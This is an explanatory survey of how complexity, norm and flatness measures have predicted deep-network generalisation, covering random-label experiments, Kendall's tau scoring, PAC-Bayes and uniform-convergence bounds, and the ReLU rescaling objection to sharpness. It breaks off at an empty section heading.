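# How well complexity and flatness measures have predicted the generalisation of deep networks

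## Generalisation, the families of measures and how predictions are scored

Generalisation is the ability of a trained model to make correct predictions on data it was not trained on. The models discussed here are deep networks, which are stacks of layers whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the network fits its training data. A network that fits its training data perfectly can still do badly on new data, and two such networks can differ widely in how badly they do.

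Researchers have proposed dozens of quantities to predict how large this loss of performance will be. A generalisation measure (many papers write "complexity measure") is a number computed from the trained network, its training data and its training run, without held-out data, that should rise and fall with the loss of performance. Some measures count the weights or add up their sizes. Others quantify how flat the training loss is around the point where training stopped. Alignment researchers have recently offered similar quantities as evidence about whether an AI system has learned behaviour its developers did not intend, so how well these measures have predicted generalisation now matters outside learning theory too.

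### The generalisation gap

The usual testing ground is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Statistical learning theory, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, set it out, assumes that the training images and all new images are independent draws from one unknown distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The true risk of a classifier $h$ is the probability that it mislabels a fresh draw, $L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) = P[h(X) \neq Y]$. Its training error $L_S(h)$ is the share of the training sample $S$ that it mislabels. The generalisation gap is the difference:

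$$\text{gap}(h) = L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) - L_S(h)$$

Because $\mathcal{D}$ is unknown, researchers can't compute the true risk. They estimate it with the test error, the fraction of held-out images that the network misclassifies.

A model with a small generalisation gap can still be inaccurate. A network that guesses at random among ten classes is wrong 90% of the time on both training images and new ones, so its gap is zero. When the training error is zero, the gap equals the test error. Modern image networks often reach that point, which may be why some papers use "generalisation error" to mean the gap and others use it to mean the true risk.

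How well a measure predicts generalisation can also depend on whether a study defines the generalisation gap in error (the share of examples the network gets wrong) or in loss. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, depends on how much probability the network gives to the right label, so a network that gives high probability to its wrong answers can have a high test loss and an ordinary test error. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) defines the gap in error, while *Rényi Sharpness* (2025), which proposes a newer flatness measure, defines it in loss.

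### Reasons to predict what a test set can measure

It is hard to estimate a network's error more accurately than with a held-out test set. With 10,000 test images and a true error of 10%, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points. To be useful, a separate predictor therefore has to provide something that a test score does not.

A measure that reliably predicts generalisation could help explain it. In *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) invited researchers to submit measures to a contest, hoping that a reliable one would lead to a better understanding of how deep learning works and to better theoretical guarantees. Such a measure could also have practical uses, such as reducing the need for a test set and so leaving more examples for training when data are scarce. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, suggest that it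 could also help researchers search for new network designs and decide whether to collect more data.

Sometimes no available test set covers the conditions a model will face, such as blurred or noisy images. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) treats measures as a way to screen candidate models for these conditions before anyone sees labels for the target data. Training accuracy minus accuracy on corrupted images combines the ordinary generalisation gap with the accuracy lost to the corruption, so the benchmark also scores measures against a target that leaves out training accuracy.

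These purposes have different requirements. A measure that ranks models well may be good enough for choosing among them even if nobody knows why it works, but an explanation has to be right about the mechanism. Valle-Pérez and Louis list seven requirements, including correct behaviour as the data, training-set size, architecture and optimiser change, and make the related point that which ones matter most depends on the application.

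### The random-label experiment

The classical explanation of good generalisation was limited capacity. The capacity of a class of models is, roughly, its ability to fit arbitrary data. If a class cannot fit noise, a good fit to the training data is evidence of a real pattern.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether this could be the reason in deep learning. They trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the networks again with the same settings. Random labels have no relation to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising. The table gives their results without data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) or weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which are designed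 for images, and the MLP is a plain network with three hidden layers of 512 units.

| Network | Weights | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | true | 100.0% | 85.75% | 14.3 |
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | random | 100.0% | 9.78% | 90.2 |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | true | 100.0% | 76.07% | 23.9 |
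| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | random | 99.82% | 9.86% | 90.0 |
| MLP | 1,735,178 | true | 100.0% | 52.39% | 47.6 |
| MLP | 1,735,178 | random | 100.0% | 10.48% | 89.5 |

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on about a million random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew.

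Inception's gap went from 14 points to 90 while its architecture, weight count and optimiser stayed the same. Any quantity that depends only on the architecture has the same value for both runs, so it cannot explain the difference. Weight count also cannot explain why the MLP's gap on true labels is more than three times Inception's, since the two networks have nearly the same number of weights.

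Training reached the memorising solutions without any change of settings, which counts against the idea that it reaches only a small, simple part of what the architecture can express. The usual regularisation methods don't explain the generalisation either. Inception generalised well without weight decay or data augmentation, and could still fit random labels with weight decay.

This does not refute the classical theorems. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that a guarantee for every possible data distribution requires limited capacity, but a network can generalise well on a particular distribution without that guarantee. The experiment does show that capacity alone cannot explain generalisation. The difference must lie in which of the many perfectly fitting networks training finds on real data.

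That shifted attention from classes of models to single trained networks, and the meaning of "complexity measure" changed too. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) notes that the term describes a whole class of models in learning theory, but one network's weights or activations in this newer literature. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that they know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of an individual model to generalisation, although such theorems exist for classes. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) gives a partial answer. If the class of all networks that score at most $\alpha$ on some measure has low capacity, a low score does bring a generalisation guarantee. The proof still depends on a class, though, and the objection stands for a measure supported only by intuition.

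Neyshabur and colleagues also said that such a measure should be much higher for networks trained on random labels than for those trained on true ones. In their view, it should also fall when extra hidden units improve generalisation, and distinguish between solutions that fit the training data equally well but were found by different training methods.

### The main families

In the formulas below, a network has $d$ layers with weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_d$, and $w$ stands for all the weights. $\hat{L}(w)$ is the training loss. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss with respect to the weights, and its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ give the loss's curvature along the corresponding eigenvectors.

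| Measure | Formula | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | $\dim(w)$ | The number of weights. |
| VC dimension | largest $n$ such that some $n$ inputs can receive all $2^n$ labellings | The most points that the architecture can label in every possible way. |
| Frobenius norm (squared) | $\sum_i \lVert W_i \rVert_F^2$ | The sum of the squares of all the weights. |
| Product of spectral norms (squared) | $\prod_i \lVert W_i \rVert_2^2$ | A cap on how much the layers together can stretch an input. |
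| Path norm (squared) | $\sum_{\text{paths}} \prod_{w_k \in \text{path}} w_k^2$ | The total strength of all routes from an input to an output. |
| Margin | $\gamma(x) = f(x)[y] - \max_{j \neq y} f(x)[j]$ | The lead of the right label's score over its closest rival. |
| Hessian trace | $\operatorname{tr}(H) = \sum_i \lambda_i$ | The curvature of the loss added up over all directions. |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | $\lambda_{\max}(H)$ | The curvature in the steepest direction. |
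| Worst-case sharpness | $\max_{\lVert \nu \rVert \le \rho} \hat{L}(w+\nu) - \hat{L}(w)$ | The largest rise in loss within a ball of radius $\rho$ around the weights. |

Parameter count and VC dimension depend only on the architecture, so they can't distinguish a network trained on true labels from the same network trained on random ones. The VC dimension of commonly used networks grows roughly with depth times the number of weights, but a small parameter count doesn't guarantee a small VC dimension. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the family of curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, which has a single parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

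Rescaling a network's weights can change their norm without changing the predicted labels. For example, in a simple network without additive constants, whose units pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero (ReLU units), halving every weight shrinks all the outputs by the same factor. Neyshabur and colleagues also point out that once a network labels every training example correctly, training can push the cross-entropy loss towards zero only by making the outputs, and hence the weights, ever larger, so the norm mostly reflects how long training went on. They therefore divide the norm by the squared margin. The margin alone is also unreliable, because scaling up the weights increases it. They summarise the margin over the whole training set with a low percentile, because the minimum depends too much on a few odd examples.

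Flatness measures look at the surroundings of the solution. At a minimum the slope of the loss is zero, so for a small change $\nu$ in the weights

$$\hat{L}(w+\nu) - \hat{L}(w) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu^{\top} H \nu$$

The largest rise within a ball of radius $\rho$ is then about $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2\lambda_{\max}$. The average rise under random Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on each weight is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\operatorname{tr}(H)$. For small perturbations, the largest eigenvalue therefore measures worst-case sharpness and the trace measures average sharpness. The two can disagree when a few directions are steep and the rest are flat.

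Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, used a worst-case measure because the Hessian's eigenvalues took too much computation. They searched a box instead of a ball and let each weight $w_i$ move by up to $\epsilon(|w_i|+1)$, with $\epsilon$ set to 0.001 or 0.0005. They approximated the maximum with ten steps of an optimiser, so their figures can understate it. Like the norms, this kind of sharpness depends on scale, and later invariant versions are meant to remove this dependence. PAC-Bayes bounds combine sharpness with a norm in a single guarantee.

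### Scoring a ranking with Kendall's tau

Most studies ask whether a measure puts models in the right order, and the usual score is Kendall's tau. Take four invented networks, all with zero training error:

| Network | Measure | Gap (points of error) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 |
| B | 20 | 12 |
| C | 30 | 7 |
| D | 40 | 9 |

Four networks make six pairs. The measure orders a pair correctly if the network with the higher value also has the larger gap. It orders A–B, A–C, A–D and C–D correctly, but orders B–C and B–D incorrectly because B has the largest gap and only the second-lowest value. Tau is the number of correct pairs minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the total number of pairs, so here it is $(4-2)/6 \approx 0.33$.

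If there are no ties and $p$ is the share of pairs in the right order, then $\tau = p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, so $p = (1+\tau)/2$. A tau of 0.4 means the measure orders 70% of pairs correctly, such as seven of the ten pairs among five networks. Random guessing would order about half the pairs correctly, giving a tau of about zero. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues use a version in which a tied pair adds nothing to the numerator, so a parameter count scores exactly zero on networks that differ only in batch size (the number of examples per training step).

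Tau ignores how far apart two gaps are, so a pair with gaps of 4.0 and 4.1 points counts as much as a pair with gaps of 4 and 12. Tau is also an average, so it can hide a kind of change on which a measure regularly fails. A later score, the robust sign-error, uses the worst case instead. Tau values are not directly comparable with other correlation coefficients. For one small network type, *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) reports the correlation between one measure and the gap as −0.63 by Spearman's coefficient, −0.44 by Kendall's tau and −0.77 by Pearson's coefficient.

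### Correlation, cause and training penalties

A high tau means that a measure correlates with the gap across a particular set of models, but not necessarily that lowering the measure makes a network generalise better. Suppose a researcher varies the batch size and finds that smaller batches give both flatter solutions and smaller gaps. The correlation is the same whether small batches reduce the gap by making solutions flatter or produce the two effects separately. In the second case, flattening a network by some other means would not reduce its gap.

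Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues calculated that, in their collection of networks, a measure that recorded only depth, and guessed at random between networks of equal depth, would have reached a tau of 0.362. They also warn against testing measures on models that differ in how many of their training labels are random, since success there may not carry over to ordinary training. A direct causal test would change only the measure, but nobody can set a trained network's norm or sharpness independently, because each results from the combination of data, architecture and training run.

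Whether a measure is useful as a training penalty is a separate question. A developer uses a measure this way by adding it to the training loss, so that training reduces it. Weight decay does this with the Frobenius norm. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, weight decay raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 86.03% without data augmentation, but lowered it from 89.31% to 89.05% with augmentation. AlexNet gained between 1.3 and 1.6 percentage points from weight decay.

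Small gains like these are weak evidence about whether the norm matters. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues give two reasons why penalising a causally important measure may not improve generalisation. The extra term may make the loss harder to minimise, or ordinary training may already keep the measure low. If a penalty does improve generalisation, that is also weak evidence that the measure matters, because the penalty changes the whole course of training and the improvement may come from another effect of that change.

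## What generalisation bounds prove about flatness and norms

*Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) based the theoretical case for flat minima on the minimum description length principle, which says that the best explanation of the data is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down. Later work replaced the principle with generalisation bounds, theorems that give an upper limit on a model's error on new data. These theorems support flatness only in combination with a norm, and for most realistic networks the limit is too high to be informative.

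### Flat regions and short descriptions

Suppose a sender wants to transmit a trained network's weights to a receiver. At a sharp minimum, a small mistake in a weight spoils the outputs, so the sender has to give the weights very precisely. At a flat minimum, rough values will do. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber made this exact with a box around the weights, inside which the network's outputs on the training inputs hardly change. Let the box extend a distance $\Delta w_i$ on either side of weight $w_i$. The sender takes the interval of allowed values, halves it repeatedly, writes one bit each time to say which half contains the weight, and stops when the remaining interval fits inside the box. Up to a constant, the number of bits for the whole network is

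$$\sum_i -\log_2 \Delta w_i$$

A weight between −1 and 1 takes about five bits to describe if the tolerance is 1/16 and four if it is 1/8. Doubling every tolerance therefore saves one bit per weight, or a million bits in a network with a million weights. Up to a constant, the total number of bits is minus the logarithm of the volume of the box defined by the tolerances, so a larger box means a shorter description.

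Hochreiter and Schmidhuber turned the bit count into a training penalty and tried it on small problems. In one test they trained ten pairs of networks, each with 20 hidden units, on 200 noisy points. The lowest possible error on this task is 9.27%. Ordinary training ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that minimum, while training with the penalty ended at most 0.25 points above it and left only one hidden unit in use.

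The principle itself guarantees nothing about new data, but Valle-Pérez and Louis point out that it has a formal counterpart. Fix a code before seeing any data. If a network makes no training errors and takes $k$ bits in that code, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $m$ training examples,

$$\text{true error} \le \frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

With 50,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, guaranteeing 10% error requires a description of the network that is at most about 7,200 bits long. For a network with a million weights, that is less than a hundredth of a bit per weight. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) reports that deep networks compress their training data even when the bits needed to encode the weights are counted. To count as compression, though, the total only has to be below the 166,000 bits or so needed to list 50,000 labels from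 ten classes, which is far more than 7,200.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the box with random noise. They apply to a network whose weights are drawn afresh from a distribution $Q$ for each prediction, and they compare $Q$ with a prior distribution $P$, which the researcher fixes before seeing the training data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, measures how far $Q$ is from $P$, and a larger divergence gives a looser bound.

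The simplest choice is to let $Q$ be the trained weights $w$ plus Gaussian noise $\nu$ of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every weight, and to let $P$ be a Gaussian of the same width centred at zero. For $N$ weights, the general formula for the divergence between two Gaussians then reduces to

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(N - N + \frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{\sigma^2} + \ln 1\right) = \frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

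Neyshabur and colleagues put this into a PAC-Bayes theorem. With $L$ for the expected loss on new data and $\hat{L}$ for the training loss, they obtain, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[L(w+\nu)] \le \hat{L}(w) + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\nu[\hat{L}(w+\nu)] - \hat{L}(w)}_{\text{expected sharpness}} + 4\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}\right)}$$

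More noise makes the last term of the bound smaller but raises the expected sharpness. A flat solution tolerates more noise before its training loss rises, so it can have a smaller bound.

This example uses 50,000 training examples, a squared norm of 1,000 and $\delta = 0.05$, with the error rate as the loss. The lower rows of the table use a tighter version of the theorem, which *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) also used.

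| | $\sigma = 0.1$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| Last term of the bound above | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| Tighter bound, no training errors under noise | 63% | 3.9% |
| Tighter bound, 3% training errors under noise | 69% | 10.5% |

A fivefold increase in tolerable noise cuts the divergence by a factor of 25. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the simpler bound on the error is more than 400%. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because it doesn't rule out an error as high as guessing would give.

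The example favours the theory because it assumes that the network can tolerate this much noise. In a network with a million weights, a squared norm of 1,000 means that a typical weight is about 0.03. Noise of 0.1 on every weight would be about three times as large, and the network would be unlikely to work. If the noise is only as large as the weights, so that $N\sigma^2 = \lVert w\rVert^2$, the divergence is $N/2$, or 500,000. That is ten times the number of training examples, and even the tighter bound is then above 99.99%. The formula no longer contains the number of weights, but the bound still depends on it through the amount of noise that the network can tolerate.

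### Why sharpness needs a norm

Sharpness is only one of the bound's two parts, and Neyshabur and colleagues argue that by itself it controls neither capacity nor generalisation. They computed Keskar and colleagues' measure of worst-case sharpness for networks trained on CIFAR-10 images with either true or random labels. In some comparisons, the networks trained on random labels were flatter, despite having much larger generalisation gaps. They also object that sharpness depends on the scale of the weights.

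To address this, they plotted expected sharpness against the divergence while varying the noise, which gives each network a curve instead of a single number. The curves were clearly lower for networks trained on true labels than for those trained on random labels. At an expected sharpness of 0.05, for example, the networks trained on random labels had larger norms.

They then compared networks that fit the same 10,000 training images perfectly but generalised differently. They produced these networks by adding "confusion sets" of different sizes, made up of randomly labelled images, to the training data. Test error rose with the size of the confusion set, as did the norms and the norm at a fixed expected sharpness. Sharpness alone tracked test error poorly. Jiang and colleagues' warning about comparing networks with different shares of random labels applies to this test.

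The combined measure did less well in a test on network size. Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Thirty-two hidden units were enough to fit the training data, but wider networks generalised better. The measure correctly fell as the width grew to 128 units, but it did not account for the further improvement in wider networks.

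### A bound below 100%

Dziugaite and Roy obtained an informative bound by changing the setup to deal with the noise problem. They gave each weight its own noise level, so that weights with little influence could receive a lot of noise. They centred the prior on the network's random starting weights instead of zero, which shortens the distance that the bound penalises. They then used gradient descent to minimise the bound, adjusting the noise levels and the centre of the noise together. The theorem allows this because it holds for every $Q$ at once. They also tuned the width of the prior, which added a small term to the bound.

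The task was to distinguish digits 0–4 from digits 5–9 in MNIST, using 55,000 training images. The table shows some of the results.

| Hidden layers | Labels | Weights | Divergence | Test error, original | Test error, noisy | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 units | true | 471,000 | 5,144 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| 3 × 600 units | true | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| 2 × 1,200 units | true | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
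| 1 × 600 units | random | 472,000 | 201,131 | 50.8% | 50.3% | vacuous |

Guessing would be wrong half the time, so an upper bound of 16–22% on the error proves that the noisy networks do better than chance. The VC dimension gives no such guarantee, since the best known upper bounds on it for these networks range from 26 million to 187 million. Dziugaite and Roy's path-norm bound became vacuous within the first pass through the training data. The contrast between true and random labels is good evidence that networks trained on real data lie in unusually large regions of low error.

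The bound is still five to seven times the error of the noisy networks, and it does not usefully rank those trained on true labels. It rises from 16.1% to 22.3% across networks whose noisy test errors differ by 0.3 points, and one of the two networks with the highest original test error has the smallest bound. These differences in error are small, but a bound that gives a real guarantee can evidently still rank networks poorly.

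The guarantee also applies to the noisy network, not to the one that training produced. Valle-Pérez and Louis's 2020 review found a similar restriction in other work. There were informative bounds for compressed versions of large networks, but every margin-based bound for deep networks that the reviewers knew of was vacuous. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) addresses unmodified trained models.

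### Bounds that grow with more data

A loose bound might still move in the right direction. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested this for training-set size. They trained a five-layer network with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST, one example at a time, until it classified 99% of the training images correctly by a margin of at least 10. They then evaluated norm-based bounds of roughly this form:

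$$\frac{B\,d\sqrt{h}}{\gamma\sqrt{m}}\;\prod_{k=1}^{d}\lVert W_k\rVert_2 \;\times\; \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{\lVert W_k - Z_k\rVert_F^2}{\lVert W_k\rVert_2^2}}$$

Here $B$ is the largest input norm, $h$ the width, $\gamma$ the margin and $Z_k$ the starting weights of layer $k$. The $\sqrt{m}$ in the denominator should shrink the bound as the amount of data $m$ grows. But the product of spectral norms grew about in proportion to $m$, and the distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as $m^{0.4}$. The bounds therefore rose at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$, while test error fell as $m^{-0.43}$. With ten times as much data, the error shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 and the bounds grow by a factor of nearly 5. Better constants would not change these growth rates. The bounds behaved better when Nagarajan and Kolter trained with larger batches, so the failure depends on the training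 settings.

Nagarajan and Kolter traced the problem to uniform convergence, the technique behind most of these bounds. A uniform convergence bound puts a single limit on the difference between training error and true error for every model in a class. Removing models that training would never produce can tighten the bound. Nagarajan and Kolter removed all such models, keeping only those that training produces on typical samples, and still found a case where the bound is useless.

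Their simplest case is a linear classifier. A few coordinates of each input carry the label, and a very large number carry only Gaussian noise. One pass of gradient descent gives weights that contain the true signal plus the sum of the training examples' noise, each multiplied by its label. On a new input, the signal adds 4 to the correct label's score and the noise adds almost nothing, because it is unrelated to the training noise, so the classifier is almost always right. On a training input, the noise matches what is stored in the weights and adds about 32. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example changes the score to about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets every example wrong.

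The reversed set is as probable as the original because Gaussian noise is symmetric. A uniform bound can exclude a small fraction of unlucky samples, but it must exclude the same samples for all classifiers, and each classifier has a different bad set. The bound must therefore still cover some classifier and a sample that it gets entirely wrong. If the classifiers' true error is at most $\epsilon$, the best uniform bound is at least $1-\epsilon$.

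Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. Test error fell as the training set grew to about 65,000 points, but when they moved each training point to the other sphere and relabelled it, the network misclassified all of the moved points. They also proved that standard PAC-Bayes bounds fail in their examples. They conjecture that training finds functions that are simple on a large scale but have tiny irregularities near the training points, and that adding noise or compressing the network removes these irregularities. That would explain why Dziugaite and Roy could get an informative bound only for a modified network. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) considered a simpler cause, that margins are distorted only around the training data, and found no strong evidence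 for it.

The result applies only to two-sided bounds and particular data distributions, and Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence may still work for training with weight decay. In *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019) replied with a proof for the linear example. They applied uniform convergence to a surrogate classifier with the harmful noise removed, and used that to bound the risk of the original. Valle-Pérez and Louis add that a bound can also avoid the problem by depending directly on the training data or by being one-sided, as their own marginal-likelihood bound is. The example does rule out the standard uniform-convergence approach, which underlies most of the norm-based measures in use.

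### Limits on uniformly tight bounds

A generalisation bound is uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every training algorithm and every data distribution. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that no bound computed only from the training set and the learned model can be uniformly tight in the overparameterised setting, where the training data leave too many possible functions open for any algorithm to learn them all.

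The reason is that the same trained model can be right or wrong about inputs it has not seen. Suppose a class of models can label a set of inputs in every possible way, the training set covers half of those inputs, and a model fits all the training labels. If the training algorithm happened to favour the true function, the model's error is zero. If the remaining labels are unrelated to the model's predictions, it gets about half of the unseen inputs wrong, so its error over the whole set is about 25%. A formula that uses only the model and the training set must give the same estimate in both cases, so the best compromise is 12.5%, which is off by about 12.5 percentage points in each. Gastpar and colleagues proved a limit of this size whenever the training set is no larger than half the VC dimension, and it affects roughly half of the combinations of algorithm and distribution they consider.

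A formula that also takes the training algorithm into account can do better. For example, if the algorithm ignores its data and always returns the same model, the training error is an unbiased estimate of the true error. For algorithms that learn, Gastpar and colleagues proved a trade-off: if an algorithm does well on a suitable family of functions, no formula can estimate its error accurately across all distributions. In one case with 11 labels, even the best estimate comes within 45 percentage points of the true error at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. That case uses arithmetic functions that are very different from image recognition, although some networks can learn functions of this type.

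Gastpar and colleagues think their first theorem covers many published norm and sharpness bounds, but they acknowledge others may disagree. They also say sharpness might still estimate error well for networks trained by ordinary gradient descent from a random start. In practice, a bound must state its assumptions about the data or the algorithm. Sharpness cannot be connected to low error in general, so where it does predict error well, the reason must be the particular combinations of data and training that people use.

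### A norm that predicts error without affecting it

Even a valid and accurate bound may not identify a cause. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) show this in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* with the support vector machine, which separates two classes with a linear boundary. It predicts the sign of $\langle w, x\rangle$, using the weight vector $w_S$ with the smallest norm among those that satisfy $y_i\langle w, x_i\rangle \ge 1$ on every training example. If no input is longer than $\rho$, a valid bound on the error grows with $\rho\lVert w_S\rVert/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples.

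Doubling the weights after training leaves every prediction and the true error unchanged, but increases the bound. Shrinking them towards zero also leaves the error unchanged, but the formula falls towards zero and stops being a valid bound, because the weights no longer satisfy the margin condition. The norm is informative only because of how the method chose it. When the classes are far apart, weights with a small norm can satisfy the condition, so a small norm is a sign of an easy problem. Dziugaite and colleagues describe the norm as an effect of the data and the method interacting. The norm can predict error well as long as that interaction stays the same, but there is no reason to expect it to predict error when someone changes it directly.

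### Loose bounds and correct rankings

Defenders of these bounds reply that the constants in most proofs are not the best possible, and that a bound may be meant to identify qualitative patterns or inspire new algorithms. Dziugaite and colleagues call this the "standard retort". Neyshabur and colleagues took this position about their own work, describing capacity as a "very crude yardstick" for studying trends. The reply has some force, because multiplying a measure by 4, or taking its square root, leaves Kendall's tau unchanged. A bound of 400% for one network and 80% for another may therefore still put them in the right order.

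But no theorem discussed here proves that the network with the smaller upper bound on its error has the smaller error, because both bounds can hold when the errors are in the opposite order. As Dziugaite and colleagues stress, whether a loose bound ranks networks correctly is therefore an empirical question, and the growth of some bounds with training-set size is already evidence that they do not. Conversely, according to Valle-Pérez and Louis's review, no rigorous theorem explains why a version of worst-case sharpness correlated best with generalisation in the tests of Jiang and colleagues.

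## The reparameterisation objection and the invariant measures built to answer it

Many different sets of weights produce the same function, so networks that generalise equally well can differ in sharpness. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) made this the best-known objection to flatness measures by showing how to make a minimum sharper without changing any of the network's predictions. Other researchers responded with measures that stay the same when the weights are changed in this way.

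### Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network

Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha$ too. In a network with one hidden layer, a researcher can therefore multiply the first weight matrix by $\alpha$ and divide the second by $\alpha$:

$$(W_1, W_2) \mapsto (\alpha W_1,\; \alpha^{-1} W_2)$$

The hidden units' outputs grow by a factor of $\alpha$ and the second layer shrinks them by the same factor, so the network's output is the same for every input. The training loss, test loss and generalisation gap therefore stay the same. In deeper networks, the layers can be multiplied by any positive factors whose product is 1 without changing the output.

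The curvature does change. Once the first layer is ten times larger, adding 0.01 to one of its weights has only a tenth of the effect it had before, and the second derivatives for that layer are 100 times smaller. If the layers have $n_1$ and $n_2$ weights, the new Hessian is

$$H' = DHD, \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} \alpha^{-1} I_{n_1} & 0 \\ 0 & \alpha I_{n_2} \end{pmatrix}$$

A network with two weights is enough to show the effect. Suppose its output is $w_1 w_2 x$, and the only training example has input 1 and target 1. The squared loss is $(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$, so every pair with $w_1 w_2 = 1$ is a minimum, and all these pairs compute the same function. At each of them the Hessian is

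$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2w_2^2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2w_1^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

| | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (0.1, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace, $2(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ | 4 | about 200 |
| Worst-case sharpness, radius 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Trace scaled by weight size, $w_1^2 H_{11} + w_2^2 H_{22}$ | 4 | 4 |

The loss is constant along the curve $w_1 w_2 = 1$, so one eigenvalue is zero and the largest equals the trace. By either measure, the second network is 50 times as sharp as the first. The scaled trace is the same for both, and most of the repairs build on that scaling.

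### The effect on each definition of flatness

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described a flat minimum as a large connected region of nearly constant error. Dinh and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this region has infinite volume at every minimum where neither layer is all zeros. They start from a small box around the minimum in which the loss hardly changes. Multiplying the first layer's weights by $\alpha > 0$ and dividing the second layer's by $\alpha$ preserves the losses in the box and multiplies its volume by $\alpha^{n_1 - n_2}$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of weights in the two layers. If these numbers differ, the box can be made arbitrarily large. If they are equal, the box's volume stays the same, but sufficiently spaced values of $\alpha$ give infinitely many boxes that do not overlap, and continuous rescaling connects them into one region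 of infinite volume. All such minima are therefore equally flat by this definition, so the volume cannot rank them.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's bit count uses a single box around the weights, so it stays finite, but it still depends on the scale of the weights. In a network with 470,400 weights in the first layer and 600 in the second, doubling the first-layer weights and halving the second-layer weights leaves the function unchanged. But it removes one bit from the description of each first-layer weight and adds one for each second-layer weight, making the total description 469,800 bits shorter.

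Rescaling can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and trace arbitrarily large. If the Hessian at a minimum isn't zero, at least one weight has positive curvature $\gamma$, and shrinking that weight's layer by a factor of 10 raises the curvature to $100\gamma$. For deeper networks, Dinh and colleagues also proved that if the Hessian has $r$ non-zero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has $n$ weights, rescaling can make at least $r - n$ eigenvalues arbitrarily large. This result addresses the possible reply that a few steep directions don't matter if the rest are flat.

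For worst-case sharpness in a ball, Dinh and colleagues shrink the first layer until its norm equals the ball's radius. The ball then includes a point where all first-layer weights are zero, so the network gives the same output for every input. The largest loss in the ball is therefore at least the loss of the best constant prediction. For example, moving $w_1$ to zero from the weights (0.1, 10) in the table raises the loss from 0 to 1. Dinh and colleagues could not prove the same result for a version of Keskar and colleagues' measure that searches only a random subspace of the weights.

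Rescaling can make the trace arbitrarily large but not arbitrarily small. In the two-weight example, $2(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ is never below 4. The eigenvalue and ball results therefore refute the claim that sharp minima must generalise badly, but not the claim that the flattest minima generalise well.

### Arbitrary changes of coordinates

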